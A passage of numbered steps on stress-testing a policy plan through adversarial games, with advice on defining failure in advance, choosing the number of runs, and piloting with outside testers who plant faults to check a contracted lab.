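6. Build a second game to break that assumption. Recruit new players and, if possible, a different designer. Give one team no other goal than to make the plan fail, and put the plan's keenest supporter on it. That team might have a lab take the contracts and run tests that are too easy to fail.

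7. Before play, write down what would count as failure and choose the number of runs. If the plan would fail in half of all runs, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it fail at least once. If it would fail in a fifth of them, the agency needs 14 runs for a 95% chance.

8. If the plan breaks, repair it and play the same attack again along with a new one. If it survives, try it on a small scale, for example with one lab and a six-month contract, and have outside testers check whether that lab's tests still catch faults that they planted.
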